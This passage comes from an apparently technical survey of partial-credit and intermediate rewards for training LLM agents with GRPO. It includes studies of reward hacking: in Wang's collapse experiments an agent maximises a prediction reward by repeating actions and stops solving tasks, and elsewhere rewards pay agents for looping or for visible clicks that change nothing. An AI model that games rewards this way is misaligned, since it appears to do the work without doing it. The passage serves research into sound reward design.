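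Another approach is to add an easy reward that does not depend on the stricter ones. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) trains a model to find the mistaken steps in an agent's record. For a failed record, the main reward is the product of two scores, one for leaving correct steps alone and one for catching real mistakes, so labelling every step the same way earns nothing. But until the model catches a mistake, the product is zero for every response in the group. The full reward therefore gives the product a weight of 0.7 and adds 0.3 for correctly saying whether the agent failed overall, which is easier to learn.

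Verma recommends something similar for agents that navigate websites. Rewards and penalties for valid tool calls, safety and repeated actions apply from the start, but the agent earns efficiency rewards only after success or verified progress. This condition can be loose early in training and become strict once the agent sometimes succeeds. Gradually changing a setting during training is called annealing, and the designer has to guess the timing, as with the fading advice in PIES.

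### An audit of 4,352 attempts

Bounded partial credit avoids the cold start without waiting for a success. Yang and colleagues adopted it after examining what their earlier reward had paid for. That reward was

$$R = \frac{P}{D}$$

where $P$ is the number of checks an attempt passed, leaving out routine ones, and $D$ is a constant for each family of tasks, set near the high end of how many checks such tasks had. It had no bonus for finishing and no upper limit. With $D = 20$, an attempt that passed 30 checks and failed would earn 1.5, while a complete success on a smaller task with 10 checks would earn 0.5.

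Of 4,352 attempts, 3,104 failed, and those failures received 50.09% of the total reward. This share makes the reward look worse than it was because there were so many failures; the average success received 1.01 and the average failure 0.41. More worrying, 158 failures scored at least 1, and 48 failures passed every scenario check the verifier ran but failed the terminal gate, the final test of whether the task was done. The formula gave each of these 48 the same reward as a success with the same number of passed checks.

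The new reward is

$$R = S + \frac{P}{P + D'}$$

where $S$ is 1 for strict success and 0 otherwise, and $D'$ is again a constant for each family, which the team adjusted using recorded attempts. Extra checks now bring less and less. With $D' = 20$, the first 20 passed checks add 0.5 and the next 20 add only 0.17.

When Yang and colleagues rescored the same attempts, successes averaged 1.50 and failures 0.24. The failures' share of the reward fell to 28.72%, and every failure scored below 1, as the formula guarantees.

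They acknowledge other limits of this reward. It sets no fixed margin between success and failure, since a failure that passes many checks can score just under 1 and a success just over. Raising the average reward also doesn't necessarily raise the chance of success. In a task with 60 checks and $D' = 20$, a success earns 1.75. A policy that succeeds half the time and otherwise passes no checks averages 0.88, while one that succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise passes 55 checks averages 1.14. Unlike potential-based rewards, this reward isn't guaranteed to preserve the best policy, and its limited range doesn't ensure stable training.

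The rescoring shows how the reward would score old attempts, but not what a policy learns from it. The team used the old reward in a first round of reinforcement learning and the new one in a second, when the model succeeded more often. Compared with a parallel second round that kept the old reward, the model trained on the new reward scored higher on three of four test suites and 0.19 points lower on the fourth. Yang and colleagues say that a matched comparison is still needed to isolate the reward's effect. The results also depended on the choice of checkpoint, since scores on three of the suites had dropped by 2.4 to 3.0 points two training steps after the one the team kept.

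### Ranking failures against one another

Placing every success above every failure doesn't determine the order among failures. In the shopping example, a group might contain only the looping attempt, the one that stops after adding a mouse and the one that never reaches the cart. Their bounded rewards are 0.67, 0.09 and 0, so only the loop has a positive advantage, and group normalisation can give its small lead as much weight as a real success would get. Training can therefore reinforce the loop even though the guarantee holds for every pair of attempts.

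*Mosaic* (2026) addresses this by limiting how much training reinforces failed attempts. It trains agents that may spread a task over several sessions, and it ranks failures that used more sessions above those that gave up early. When every attempt in a group fails, it sets any positive advantage to zero, so training discourages some failures without directly encouraging others. This weakens the effect of a bad ranking but doesn't remove it, because making some attempts less likely leaves more probability for the rest, including other failures.

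A better ranking of failures would help more. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) has a coding agent compare its own attempts. The agent judges failures by signs of useful progress, such as searching the right part of the code or making a recoverable mistake, and successes by whether the fix is efficient, targeted and tested. These comparisons adjust the attempts' scores, with a limit on the size of the adjustments that keeps passing attempts above failing ones. The ranking of failures still depends on the agent's own judgement.

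*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead ranks failures by the same checks that decide success. Suppose a user asks an agent to move a wake-up alarm earlier and switch off two others. An agent that only reads the list of alarms passes none of the three checks, while one that moves the alarm and switches off one of the others passes two. The score is the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) plus 0.5 times the share of checks passed at the end, so a failure always earns less than 0.5 and a success earns 1.5. Undoing a change lowers the share again, so a loop like the shopping agent's gains nothing.

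Ma and colleagues note that the best policies stay the same when the task is solvable, because only a policy that always succeeds can average 1.5. If no policy can always succeed, partial completion can again make up for a lower success rate.

They tested this score on AppWorld, where agents complete everyday tasks across several apps. One version used it only to compare whole attempts, while the full method also gave each turn credit for the progress made from that turn onward. The table shows average success over three training runs on tasks with familiar apps:

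| Model size | Outcome only | Bounded credit for the attempt | Credit for turns as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 66.3% | 65.4% | 71.5% |
| 9 billion parameters | 72.8% | 74.8% | 78.2% |
| 35 billion parameters | 75.0% | 76.4% | 78.7% |

Across these tasks and a second set with unfamiliar apps, bounded credit for the whole attempt changed success by −1.7 to +2.0 points, within the variation between runs. This was not a hard test of learning from failures, because the untrained models already solved 18% to 37% of the tasks with familiar apps, and many groups would have contained a success anyway. Also crediting individual turns beat the outcome reward at every model size on both sets, by 1.4 to 6.5 points. As in Huang and colleagues' search experiments, most of the gain came from giving credit to the steps that earned it.

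## Can a small intermediate reward take over training?

Giving an intermediate reward a small weight, such as a bonus of 0.03 when success is worth 1, ensures that a failed attempt never outscores a success. But GRPO trains on normalised advantages instead of raw rewards, and normalisation cancels the weight in a group where every attempt fails.

Suppose four attempts fail and earn bonuses of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Their mean is 0.015 and their standard deviation is about 0.011. The table shows each attempt's advantage in this group, in a group with bonuses ten times as large, and in a group where the last attempt succeeds.

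| Rewards in the group | GRPO advantages | Mean subtracted, no division |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −0.015, −0.005, 0.005, 0.015 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −0.15, −0.05, 0.05, 0.15 |
| 0, 0.01, 0.02, 1.03 | −0.60, −0.58, −0.55, 1.73 | −0.265, −0.255, −0.245, 0.765 |

When every attempt fails, making the bonuses ten times larger leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. The failure with the largest bonus gets an advantage of 1.34, more than three quarters of what a lone success gets. When one attempt succeeds, the bonuses have little effect, and the gap in advantage between the failures with bonuses of 0 and 0.02 shrinks from 1.79 to about 0.05.

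Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive the general formula for groups in which the main reward is the same for everyone. If attempt $i$ earns a bonus $b_i$ with weight $\lambda$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda(b_i-\bar b)}{\lambda\sigma_b+\epsilon} = \frac{b_i-\bar b}{\sigma_b+\epsilon/\lambda}$$

where $\bar b$ and $\sigma_b$ are the mean and standard deviation of the bonuses, and $\epsilon$ is the small constant that keeps the denominator above zero. The weight survives only in $\epsilon/\lambda$. With $\epsilon$ at one millionth and bonuses of 0, 1, 2 and 3 times $\lambda$, a designer would have to lower $\lambda$ to about a millionth to halve the advantages.

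A correctness gate does not prevent the same thing from happening when every attempt succeeds. If four shopping attempts all end in a correct order and one agent pressed the cart button an extra time, a gated bonus of almost any size gives that attempt an advantage of 1.73.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes these algorithms as differing mainly in how they treat the standard deviation of rewards within a group. Once a designer adds a bonus, DAPO has to filter out uninformative groups by correctness alone, because the bonus gives failed attempts different total rewards.

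### An agent that predicted well and stopped solving tasks

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested what this cancellation does over whole training runs. The main experiments used ALFWorld, the household simulator, and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. At each step the agent predicted what it would observe next, including its location and the state of nearby containers. A program compared the prediction with the actual observation and gave it a score $\Phi_t$ between 0 and 1. The agent then earned

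$$r_t = \lambda(\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1})$$

with $\lambda = 0.1$, plus 10 for completing the task.

These rewards add up over an attempt to $\lambda(\Phi_T-\Phi_0)$, which is never more than 0.1, or 1% of the reward for success. Although they resemble potential-based rewards, the theorem that such rewards leave the best policy unchanged does not apply, because the potential here depends on the policy's own predictions.

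The limit on the total also gave less protection than it seems to, because the training software normalised each step's reward against the rewards of every step in a group's four attempts, up to 200 numbers, instead of comparing totals. If prediction scores alternate between 0.5 and 0.9, the step rewards are 0.04 and −0.04. These cancel over the attempt, but in a pool of such rewards each one is a standard deviation from the mean.

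Wang proves a version of the cancellation that includes the agent's other small reward, a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions. If the prediction rewards vary much more than the penalties, $\lambda$ cancels from the advantages in an all-fail group. If the penalties vary much more, they determine the advantages and $\lambda$ again has no effect. It matters only when the two vary by similar amounts. A sweep over $\lambda$ with the 4-billion-parameter model fits this:

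| $\lambda$ | Size of advantages in all-fail groups | Success at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | up to about 7.3 | 1.0% |
| 0.03 | up to about 9.1 | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | up to about 7.2 | 1.0% |

Without the prediction reward, the same model reached 49.5%.

With $\lambda = 0.1$, success rose to 34.4% by training step 25, then fell to zero by step 85. By then the agent's predictions were always right, and its attempts ran to the 50-step limit. Wang replayed a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent and found that it repeated its previous action 93% of the time. It visited 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6 for a healthy agent, and took fewer invalid actions. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprise doesn't stay in a dark room.

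The collapse reinforces itself because, as the agent succeeds less often, more groups fail entirely, and the prediction reward has more influence in those groups. In two runs that recorded the share of all-fail groups, that share rose to 100%. These runs used groups of 8 and 16, so larger groups did not prevent the collapse.

### What prevented the collapse

Wang then changed one part of the setup at a time. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's success on 140 household tasks, with one figure per training run.

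| Training setup | Success |
|---|---|
| GRPO, no prediction reward | 42.9%, 40.7%, 48.6% |
| GRPO with prediction reward | 0.7%, 0.0% |
| Prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 52.9% |
| No prediction reward, no division | 57.9% |
| Prediction reward, all-fail groups dropped | 40.7% |
| Prediction reward, normalised separately and capped | 27.9%, 32.1% |

Removing the division from the start prevented the collapse, but the agent still did at least as well without the prediction reward. Removing the division after a collapse did not restore performance. An agent that had already spent 70 steps at zero success solved nothing in another 50 steps, because it had no successes to learn from.

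Tests of other algorithms also suggest that dividing by the group's standard deviation causes the collapse. PPO, which uses a learned baseline instead of group statistics, did not collapse and ended at 37.5%, though Wang ran no PPO agent without the prediction reward for comparison. Two other methods that don't divide by the standard deviation also avoided collapse, while GiGPO, which does, fell to zero.

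Three other rewards, however, were normalised in the same way without a collapse, so division alone does not make a small reward destructive. The first was for the agent's stated confidence, the second for recalling earlier observations, and the third for increases in prediction accuracy, with no penalty for decreases. Agents trained with them ended at 38.6%, 44.3% and 32.1%, compared with an average of 44.1% without such a reward. Wang attributes the differences to how long each reward keeps varying within groups. Stated confidence, for example, soon became nearly constant and so stopped affecting the advantages.

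Wang replaced the prediction scores with a placebo reward, random numbers that varied by the same amount. This helps to separate the effect of variation from that of the agent exploiting the reward. Success fell to 23.4% but never stuck at zero. Random variation was therefore enough to reduce success, but the complete collapse seems to have required a reward that the agent could raise through its own behaviour.

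Other placebos tested whether learning to predict was useful. In these tests, the model trained directly on the correct text, as in ordinary supervised learning, and its predictions did not affect the reward. In one set of runs, this raised success from 42.9% to 68.6%, but training on shuffled predictions gave 81.4% and training on random vocabulary gave 87.1%. The gain therefore came from the extra training updates, not from knowledge of the environment.

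The collapse also appeared in WebShop, where the agent earns a score between 0 and 1 for how well its purchase matches the request. With the prediction reward, success was about 1% on an easy version and 0.5% on a hard one, compared with 60.4% and 29.2% without it. Strict all-fail groups do not form in WebShop, so a small reward can dominate whenever the main reward varies little within a group, even if it isn't exactly constant.

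This study has a single author and covers one model family, one agent framework and one way of scoring predictions, at a quarter of the usual training budget. Most variants were run only once, so small differences between the remedies mean little. The evidence for the collapse is much stronger, because it occurred in all eleven runs that kept the prediction reward and the ordinary division throughout. Wang also registered predictions in advance and reported those that proved wrong, such as the prediction that the largest model would collapse last.

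The explanation is somewhat less certain than the collapse. Wang did not record how much of the variation in all-fail groups came from prediction rewards and how much from penalties, and relies instead on the finding that agents with only the penalties did not collapse. Two of three 8-billion-parameter agents also collapsed when they trained on correct predictions as text. Group normalisation can't explain those cases, because there was no prediction reward to amplify.

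### The same variation as a source of learning

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, start from the same fact about all-fail groups and treat it as an opportunity. Much of their paper concerns penalties for forbidden actions, but they also test rewards for progress. Let $O$ be the outcome reward, $\Phi$ a measure of progress and $\beta$ its weight, so that an attempt earns $R = O+\beta\Phi$. Its distance from the group's mean is

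$$R-\bar R = (O-\bar O)+\beta(\Phi-\bar\Phi)$$

Squaring this and averaging over the group gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}(O)+\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi)+2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(O,\Phi)$$

When every attempt fails, $O$ is constant, so the variance is just $\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi)$ and the standard deviation is $\beta\sigma_\Phi$. Dividing $\beta(\Phi-\bar\Phi)$ by $\beta\sigma_\Phi$ cancels $\beta$, which is Wang's result again. In a mixed group, the covariance is positive if the successful attempts made more progress than the failed ones, and negative if they made less.

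Li and Shi conclude that a progress reward can help only if attempts at the same task reach different levels of progress. They call this reachability, and a developer can check it before training by running the starting model a few times. Variation makes an update possible but doesn't ensure that the update favours useful behaviour, and per-turn rewards for customer-service agents have sometimes pushed training in the wrong direction. Li and Shi therefore also require that the progress measure rise as the agent gets closer to solving the task.

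Their main test used Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A proof in Lean proceeds by steps called tactics, and after each one Lean reports which goals remain to be proved. In one algebra problem, the number of goals fell from three to two, then one, then zero. The outcome reward pays only for the finished proof, while the progress reward pays for each verified drop and goes to the tokens of the step that caused it. Li and Shi normalised the two rewards separately and ran each setup five times:

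| Model size | Reward | Optimiser | Iterations to 90% success | Runs that diverged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Outcome and progress | Muon | 4.4 | 0 of 5 |
| 4 billion | Outcome only | Muon | 7.0 | 1 of 5 |
| 30 billion | Outcome and progress | Muon | 5.4 | 0 of 5 |
| 30 billion | Outcome only | Muon | 8.5 | 3 of 5 |
| 30 billion | Outcome only | AdamW | 19.2 | 0 of 5 |

The iteration counts leave out the runs that diverged, so the figure of 8.5 is based on only two runs. Every setup that avoided divergence ended at or near 100% success, so progress rewards made training faster and more stable but did not noticeably raise the final success rate. The larger gap at 30 billion parameters, 5.4 against 19.2, also reflects a change of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the model's weights. The comparison has no AdamW runs with the progress reward.

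The five runs per setup matter because an earlier pilot had misled the researchers. In that pilot, a single run with the progress reward was 2.4 times as fast as one without it, but the advantage reversed when they repeated the same setup.

As expected from the variance argument, every iteration produced a reward-based update when progress rewards were used. With outcome rewards alone, about 16 of the 40 iterations in each run produced none, because every attempt in those iterations had failed.

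### When progress is out of reach

In software repair, by contrast, the intermediate reward could neither help nor harm, whatever its weight. The natural measure of progress there is the share of hidden tests that a fix makes pass. Of 48 repair tasks that Li and Shi examined, two thirds had only one failing test, so this share could only be 0 or 1, the same as the outcome. On the remaining tasks, they ran a 30-billion-parameter model 156 times, and every attempt scored zero. They found this from the starting model's attempts, before any training.

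An intermediate reward also can't reinforce a required step that the agent never tries. In another task, an agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped this, the system reported success but changed nothing. The agent never tried the required step, and training with outcome rewards, DAPO or progress rewards all ended with a success rate of zero. When every attempt fails, an intermediate reward can only favor some failures over others. A single demonstration raised success on new instances to 100%. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) likewise treats exploration as the central problem on hard tasks.

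Rewarding an agent for things it can easily do can change its behaviour without producing any success. Li and Shi trained an 8-billion-parameter model to fix bugs, rewarding it for running tests and making edits and penalising it for habits such as repeating failed commands. In two runs, productive actions rose from about 1.5 per attempt to 6.5 and 11.4, but the model still fixed essentially no bugs. They suggest that better habits may precede success in a stronger model, but their experiment doesn't test this.

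### Why one reward harmed and the other helped

The two studies differ in at least four ways, any of which could explain their opposite results.

| | Wang | Li and Shi |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded | Accurate predictions | Goals proved |
| Normalisation | Together with the task reward | Separate for each reward |
| Optimiser | AdamW | Muon |
| Task | Household tasks of up to 50 steps | Algebra proofs |

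Whether an intermediate reward takes over training most plausibly depends on what the agent is rewarded for. An agent can predict perfectly by staying where it is, but it can't close every goal in a proof without proving the theorem. Progress rewards can still be exploited. If steps that create new goals carry no penalty, a policy could split a goal into trivial parts and collect a reward for closing each one.

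A third study, *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026), supports this explanation because it rewards progress without normalising the rewards separately. It builds computer tasks from hidden complete solutions, so a program can compare the agent's files with the correct intermediate state after every turn. The agent's reward is 1 for success plus 0.25 times its final progress. Progress falls if the agent destroys finished work, and a stage counts only to the extent that the stages it depends on are complete.

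With a 9-billion-parameter model, the average score on 18 test tasks was 0.25 under outcome rewards and 0.28 when progress and outcome rewards were normalised together within each group. The share of tasks solved in one attempt stayed at 6%. Comparing rewards turn by turn raised the average score to 0.29 and the number of tasks solved within five attempts from about one to two. These gains are small enough to be due to chance, but training did not collapse, even though the progress weight of 0.25 cancels out in groups where every attempt fails, just as Wang's 0.1 does.

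A poorly chosen intermediate reward doesn't always take over training, however. Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model with credit for any valid proof step, which a policy could earn without getting closer to a proof. Training still made progress in all three runs, though something else in their setup may have limited the damage.

One possible fix is to normalise the bonus separately and then multiply it by 0.1. The four failures at the start of this section would then get advantages of about −0.13, −0.04, 0.04 and 0.13. The weight still has an effect because the algorithm applies it after the division. Wang tested a capped version of this method and saw no collapse, but both runs did worse than GRPO without the prediction reward. Separate normalisation still stretches tiny differences between bonuses to a fixed size, so it limits a bad reward's influence without making the reward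 useful.

The role of the optimiser is harder to judge. Li and Shi recommend Muon because it bounds the size of updates, and they report that some early runs with progress rewards collapsed under less stable training. Yet in their comparison, outcome-only training diverged more often with Muon than with AdamW. Because both optimisers rescale gradients, a small bonus could have a large effect if nearly every group fails for many steps in a row, even without division by the group's standard deviation.

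The tasks differ in how long all-fail groups last. The 4-billion-parameter prover reached 90% success within about seven iterations even without progress rewards, so a misleading bonus would have had little time to drive training by itself. On the household tasks, a model of the same size still failed about half the time after 150 training steps.

### An experiment to separate the causes

The decisive experiment would test every combination of three bonuses and three types of normalisation, keeping the task, model and optimiser fixed. The bonuses would be one for progress, one for accurate predictions, and the progress bonus shuffled among the attempts in each group. The normalisations would be joint normalisation, subtracting the mean without dividing, and separate normalisation at a fixed weight. Running each combination five times would take 45 runs per task.

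Both tasks allow this. In ALFWorld, progress could mean finding, picking up and placing the right object. In Lean, the agent could predict how many goals will remain after its next step, and it could always be correct by choosing steps that change nothing.

The shuffled bonus follows a control that Gwak and Ritter propose, similar to the one Huang and colleagues used for search credit. Gwak and Ritter rewarded a small model for patterns in its own uncertainty, which raised its average accuracy on four benchmarks from 25.5% to 27.6%. Rewarding it with random scores instead gave 26.0%, and the difference between the two methods was within the margin of error. Wang's success with random text makes it more important to rule out a similar effect in the theorem-proving results.

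If both the progress and prediction bonuses caused a collapse under joint normalisation, the division would be the main cause. If only the prediction bonus did, the cause would be the behaviour it rewards. If shuffled progress helped as much as real progress, the benefit would come from having some variation to train on, not from identifying better attempts. Repeating the joint-normalisation runs with the other optimiser, and with a weaker starting model that fails for longer, would test the remaining explanations.

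The runs should also record how much of the variation within each group comes from each reward, which researchers often infer after the fact. For example, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) suggests that partial credit for overlapping words helped because it kept rewards within a group from being identical, but the researchers had not logged the variation.

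An easier first test would be to put a progress reward into Wang's ALFWorld setup and leave everything else unchanged. If training collapsed, that would show that rewarding real progress is not enough to make a small reward safe under joint normalisation.

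## Testing an intermediate reward on recorded attempts

Comparing rewards through dozens of training runs takes a lot of compute, so a designer may first test a reward on recorded attempts. In the simplest test, the designer runs an agent on a set of tasks without training it, records each attempt's intermediate score and whether the attempt succeeded, and measures how well the two agree.

### Measures of agreement

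Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at one task. The four successes score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the six failures score 0.85, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

The point-biserial correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between a score and a yes-or-no result, coded as 1 or 0. It equals

$$r = \frac{M_1-M_0}{s}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where $M_1$ and $M_0$ are the average scores of successes and failures, $s$ is the standard deviation of all the scores and $p$ is the share of attempts that succeed. Here the averages are 0.75 and 0.39, and the correlation is 0.66. The Spearman correlation uses each score's rank instead of its value, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Here it is 0.64.

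The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5. The example has 24 success-failure pairs. The failure at 0.85 outscores three of the successes, and the success scores higher in the other 21 pairs, so the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875. *ARCHER* (2026) computes the correlation and the AUROC separately for each family of rewards, so a designer can see which parts of a reward agree with correctness.

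A score is calibrated if it matches the success rate, so that 70% of the attempts scoring 0.7 succeed. To compute the expected calibration error, researchers sort attempts into bins by score, find the gap between each bin's average score and its success rate, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. In the example, the five lowest scores average 0.3 and none of those attempts succeeds, while the five highest average 0.77 and four of the five succeed. The gaps are 0.3 and 0.03, and because the two bins are the same size, the error is their simple average, 0.165.

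The high-progress failure rate is the share of attempts scoring above some threshold that fail. In the example, two attempts score above 0.8 and one of them failed, so the rate is 50%. The rate matters because training pushes the policy towards the highest scores, where an AUROC of 0.875 does little to rule out failures. Yang and colleagues checked for the same fault by counting failures that scored as high as successes. Two high-scoring attempts are far too few to estimate the rate, and a designer may need many recordings to get enough because few early attempts may score that high.

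Halving every score in the example would not change either correlation or the AUROC, but it would worsen the calibration and leave no attempt above 0.8. Whether the halving matters depends on how training uses the score. GRPO's normalisation cancels the halving if the score is the whole reward, but not if the designer adds the score to an outcome reward that varies within the group.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

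A test that pools several tasks can make a useless reward look good. Suppose an agent succeeds in eight of ten attempts at an easy task and two of ten at a hard one. A reward that gives 0.8 to every attempt at the easy task and 0.2 to every attempt at the hard one has a pooled AUROC of 0.80. Within each task, every attempt gets the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5 and GRPO would get no training signal from it. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict what a robot will see, reports correlations for each task alongside the pooled ones because pooling can mix differences between tasks with differences within a task.

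Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, avoid this problem by comparing only attempts at the same task. Their measure, pairwise accuracy, is the share of pairs of one success and one failure in which the success has the higher score. They also work out that when training subtracts the group's average, a score can be higher or lower than an attempt's chance of success, as long as the error is the same for every attempt in the group.

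An intermediate reward can be useful even if it agrees only modestly with final success. In one study, researchers trained a coding agent on unfinished attempts, which a language model scored against a checklist for each task. A stronger model had written the checklists after comparing earlier successes and failures. When two attempts were compared, the scores agreed with the final tests only about 60–65% of the time. The trained agent still solved 51.6% of the test problems, compared with 49.7% for an agent trained on complete attempts and their test results, and its training used about half as many tokens. This may be because errors in individual comparisons partly cancel over many groups of attempts. The method also discarded groups in which the judging model could not tell the attempts apart.

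Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *ARCO* that a search agent's early searches, later searches and final answers tend to score in different ranges. A designer who compares scores for single steps at different positions may therefore mistake a late step for a weak one.

### Clicks, judgements and database records

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, applied several of these measures to rewards for agents that use websites. They had a language model generate 500 websites for shopping, banking, education and other purposes, and then compared three ways of scoring an attempt:

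- A surface score rewarded visible changes such as clicks and edits to forms.
- A language model judged from the displayed pages how much of the task was complete.
- A program checked the site's database and other records, for instance whether the right product was in the cart.

One of their examples, buying a wireless mouse for under $30, is almost the same as the shopping task. In the first generated version of the site, pressing "add to cart" changed the page but not the cart's record in the database. An agent would still have earned a reward for visible clicks, and a judge looking at the page could have wrongly concluded that the mouse was in the cart.

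Zhang and colleagues recorded attempts by partly trained agents on websites held back from training. The database score had the best AUROC, Spearman correlation and calibration, and the lowest failure rate among attempts with progress above 0.8. The surface score was often high for failed attempts. The language model's scores were better than the surface score, but they were too high for attempts where the pages looked right and the database was wrong.

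Some of this advantage is built in, because the database score and the success check come from the same description of the task. The calibration result is also puzzling. Zhang and colleagues describe each condition in the score as necessary, yet about 70% of the attempts that ended with a score of 0.7 succeeded. If every condition had to hold at the end, all of those attempts should have failed, so a successful attempt must be able to skip or later undo some conditions.

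Adding the database score to the outcome reward raised the agent's success rate on WebShop, which has its own success check, from 37.2% to 43.8%. But Zhang and colleagues don't report training any agents with the surface score or the language model's judgements, so their study doesn't show whether the reward that does best on recorded attempts also trains the best agent.

A program sorted the failed attempts by cause. It first checked whether the task was possible, then whether the site had made or rejected an invalid update. It labelled a remaining failure "reward mismatch" if its final progress was above 0.8. It counted the other failures as the agent's own mistakes, such as choosing the wrong button. The label gives a designer a list of attempts to inspect, but it doesn't prove that the reward is faulty. For example, an agent that meets nine of ten equally weighted conditions and then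 runs out of time gets the same label.

The first check matters for any test of this kind because a failure on an impossible task would count against a reward even if the agent had made every sensible step. Before repairs, only 48.6% of the tasks on the generated websites were possible.

### High correlation and poor training

A reward can correlate almost perfectly with success and still not be enough on its own to train an agent. *MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to sit on a movable chair. A vision-language model scored how well videos of the robot matched the description "a humanoid robot sitting on a chair". A second network learned from these scores to rate the robot's position at each moment. The final reward combined a visual reward based on these ratings with the benchmark's task reward.

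Across 100 recorded attempts, the video score had a correlation of 0.91 with success, the learned rating 0.96 and the combined reward 0.98. But an agent trained only on the visual reward averaged 2.6 points out of a possible 1,000, while one trained only on the task reward earned 512 and one trained on both earned 757. On three other tasks, agents trained only on the visual reward also earned fewer than ten points.

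The correlation shows that the ratings separate successes from failures, but not that they rank failures usefully, which an agent needs before its first success. The visual reward also compared the robot with its own ten best-scoring recordings so far, which may have offered little guidance while all ten were poor.

In half of the attempts, the raw video score tended to fall as the task reward rose, but averaging over whole attempts hid this. The average score can therefore agree with success even when the score is a poor guide from one moment to the next.

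In *Achieve What You Imagined*, Qiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern with a robot arm. Their policy generates a video of the task being done along with the actions to do it. A separate model predicts a video of what those actions would lead to, and the reward is higher when the two videos match and the last predicted frame resembles the goal. Predicted successes scored clearly higher than predicted failures on closing a laptop and stacking cups, but the scores overlapped heavily on placing a toy duck in a basket and pushing a block into position. After training, the real robot improved on all four tasks, and its success rate on pushing the block rose from 23.3% to 48.9%.

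The success labels in this test came from a classifier applied to the same model's predicted frames. If the model wrongly predicted that a cup had landed on the stack, the reward and the success label could both be wrong in the same way and would appear to agree. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation holds only within the model's predictions. Success labels from the real robot would avoid this shared error.

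### Recalibrating a customer-service reward

Recorded attempts can also help in redesigning a reward. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, trained agents to handle airline customers' requests in Tau-Bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. An attempt succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the right state. Each task comes with a list of correct tool calls, so the researchers could sort the agent's turns into tiers and reward each tier differently. They then analysed 5,952 attempts from training with these rewards:

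| Type of turn | Original reward | Frequency in passing attempts | Frequency in failing attempts | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly matches a listed call | 1.0 | 68.4% | 1.3% | 1.0 |
| Partly matches a listed call | 0.5 to 0.99 | 54.2% | 45.8% | Unchanged |
| Only looks up information | 0.3 | 50.1% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Makes an unlisted change to the database | 0.1 | 1.0% | 2.6% | −0.1 |
| Causes an error | −0.1 | 12.0% | 88.0% | −0.1 |

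Ordinary messages earned nothing, and duplicate calls received a penalty of 0.2. The frequency of lookups differed by only 0.1 percentage points between passing and failing attempts. Modecrua and colleagues therefore removed the original reward of 0.3 for lookups, even though it seems sensible to reward them, since an agent must read a reservation before changing it. Unlisted changes to the database were slightly more common in failures, so the team began penalizing them.

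The percentages are hard to interpret. For partial matches and errors, the two figures add up to 100%, as if they showed how those turns divide between passes and failures, but the figures for exact matches and unlisted changes don't. The large gap for exact matches is unsurprising, because the listed calls are the ones that put the database into the right state.

Modecrua and colleagues call their procedure Iterative Reward Calibration. It has four steps:

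1. Collect attempts and sort their turns into tiers.
2. For each tier, compute the point-biserial correlation between an attempt containing that type of turn and its success.
3. Set the tier's reward in proportion to this correlation, or to zero if the correlation is weak.
4. Calculate the advantages that training would produce, and check that they encourage or discourage each tier as intended.

The steps repeat until no tier has an advantage with the wrong sign and the average reward correlates well enough with success. This usually took two or three rounds. The values in the table follow the third step only loosely. For example, errors had by far the largest negative gap, yet their penalty didn't change and is now equal to the new penalty for unlisted changes.

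The fourth step, which is the most original, matters because a positive reward doesn't guarantee a positive advantage. The training method first normalised the rewards for turns at the same point in different attempts. It then calculated each turn's advantage by adding its own normalised reward, those of later turns and the normalised outcome. For lookups, the turn rewards contributed an average of +0.05, but with the outcome included the advantage was −0.65, so training discouraged the lookups that the designers had meant to encourage. The sign was also wrong for partial matches, where the turn rewards contributed +0.11 but the advantage was −0.11.

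The figure for lookups is hard to reconcile with their even split between passes and failures. If lookups were equally common in both, the outcome should contribute about zero on average. Failed attempts may each have contained more lookups than passing ones, but Modecrua and colleagues don't discuss this.

To correct the signs, they changed how the algorithm combines the rewards. For each turn, it first adds up the turn's own reward, the later ones and the outcome, with a discount for delay:

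$$G_k = r_k + 0.9\,r_{k+1} + 0.9^2\,r_{k+2} + \dots + 0.9^{K-k}\,o$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward for turn $k$, $o$ is the outcome reward and $K$ is the number of turns. Because of the discount, the outcome counts for less in early turns. The algorithm then applies group normalisation to these totals and adds 0.3 times the normalised outcome to get each turn's advantage. On the same recorded attempts, this formula gave no tier the wrong sign, but it lowered the correlation between advantages and outcomes from 0.84 to 0.49.

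### Results at two model sizes

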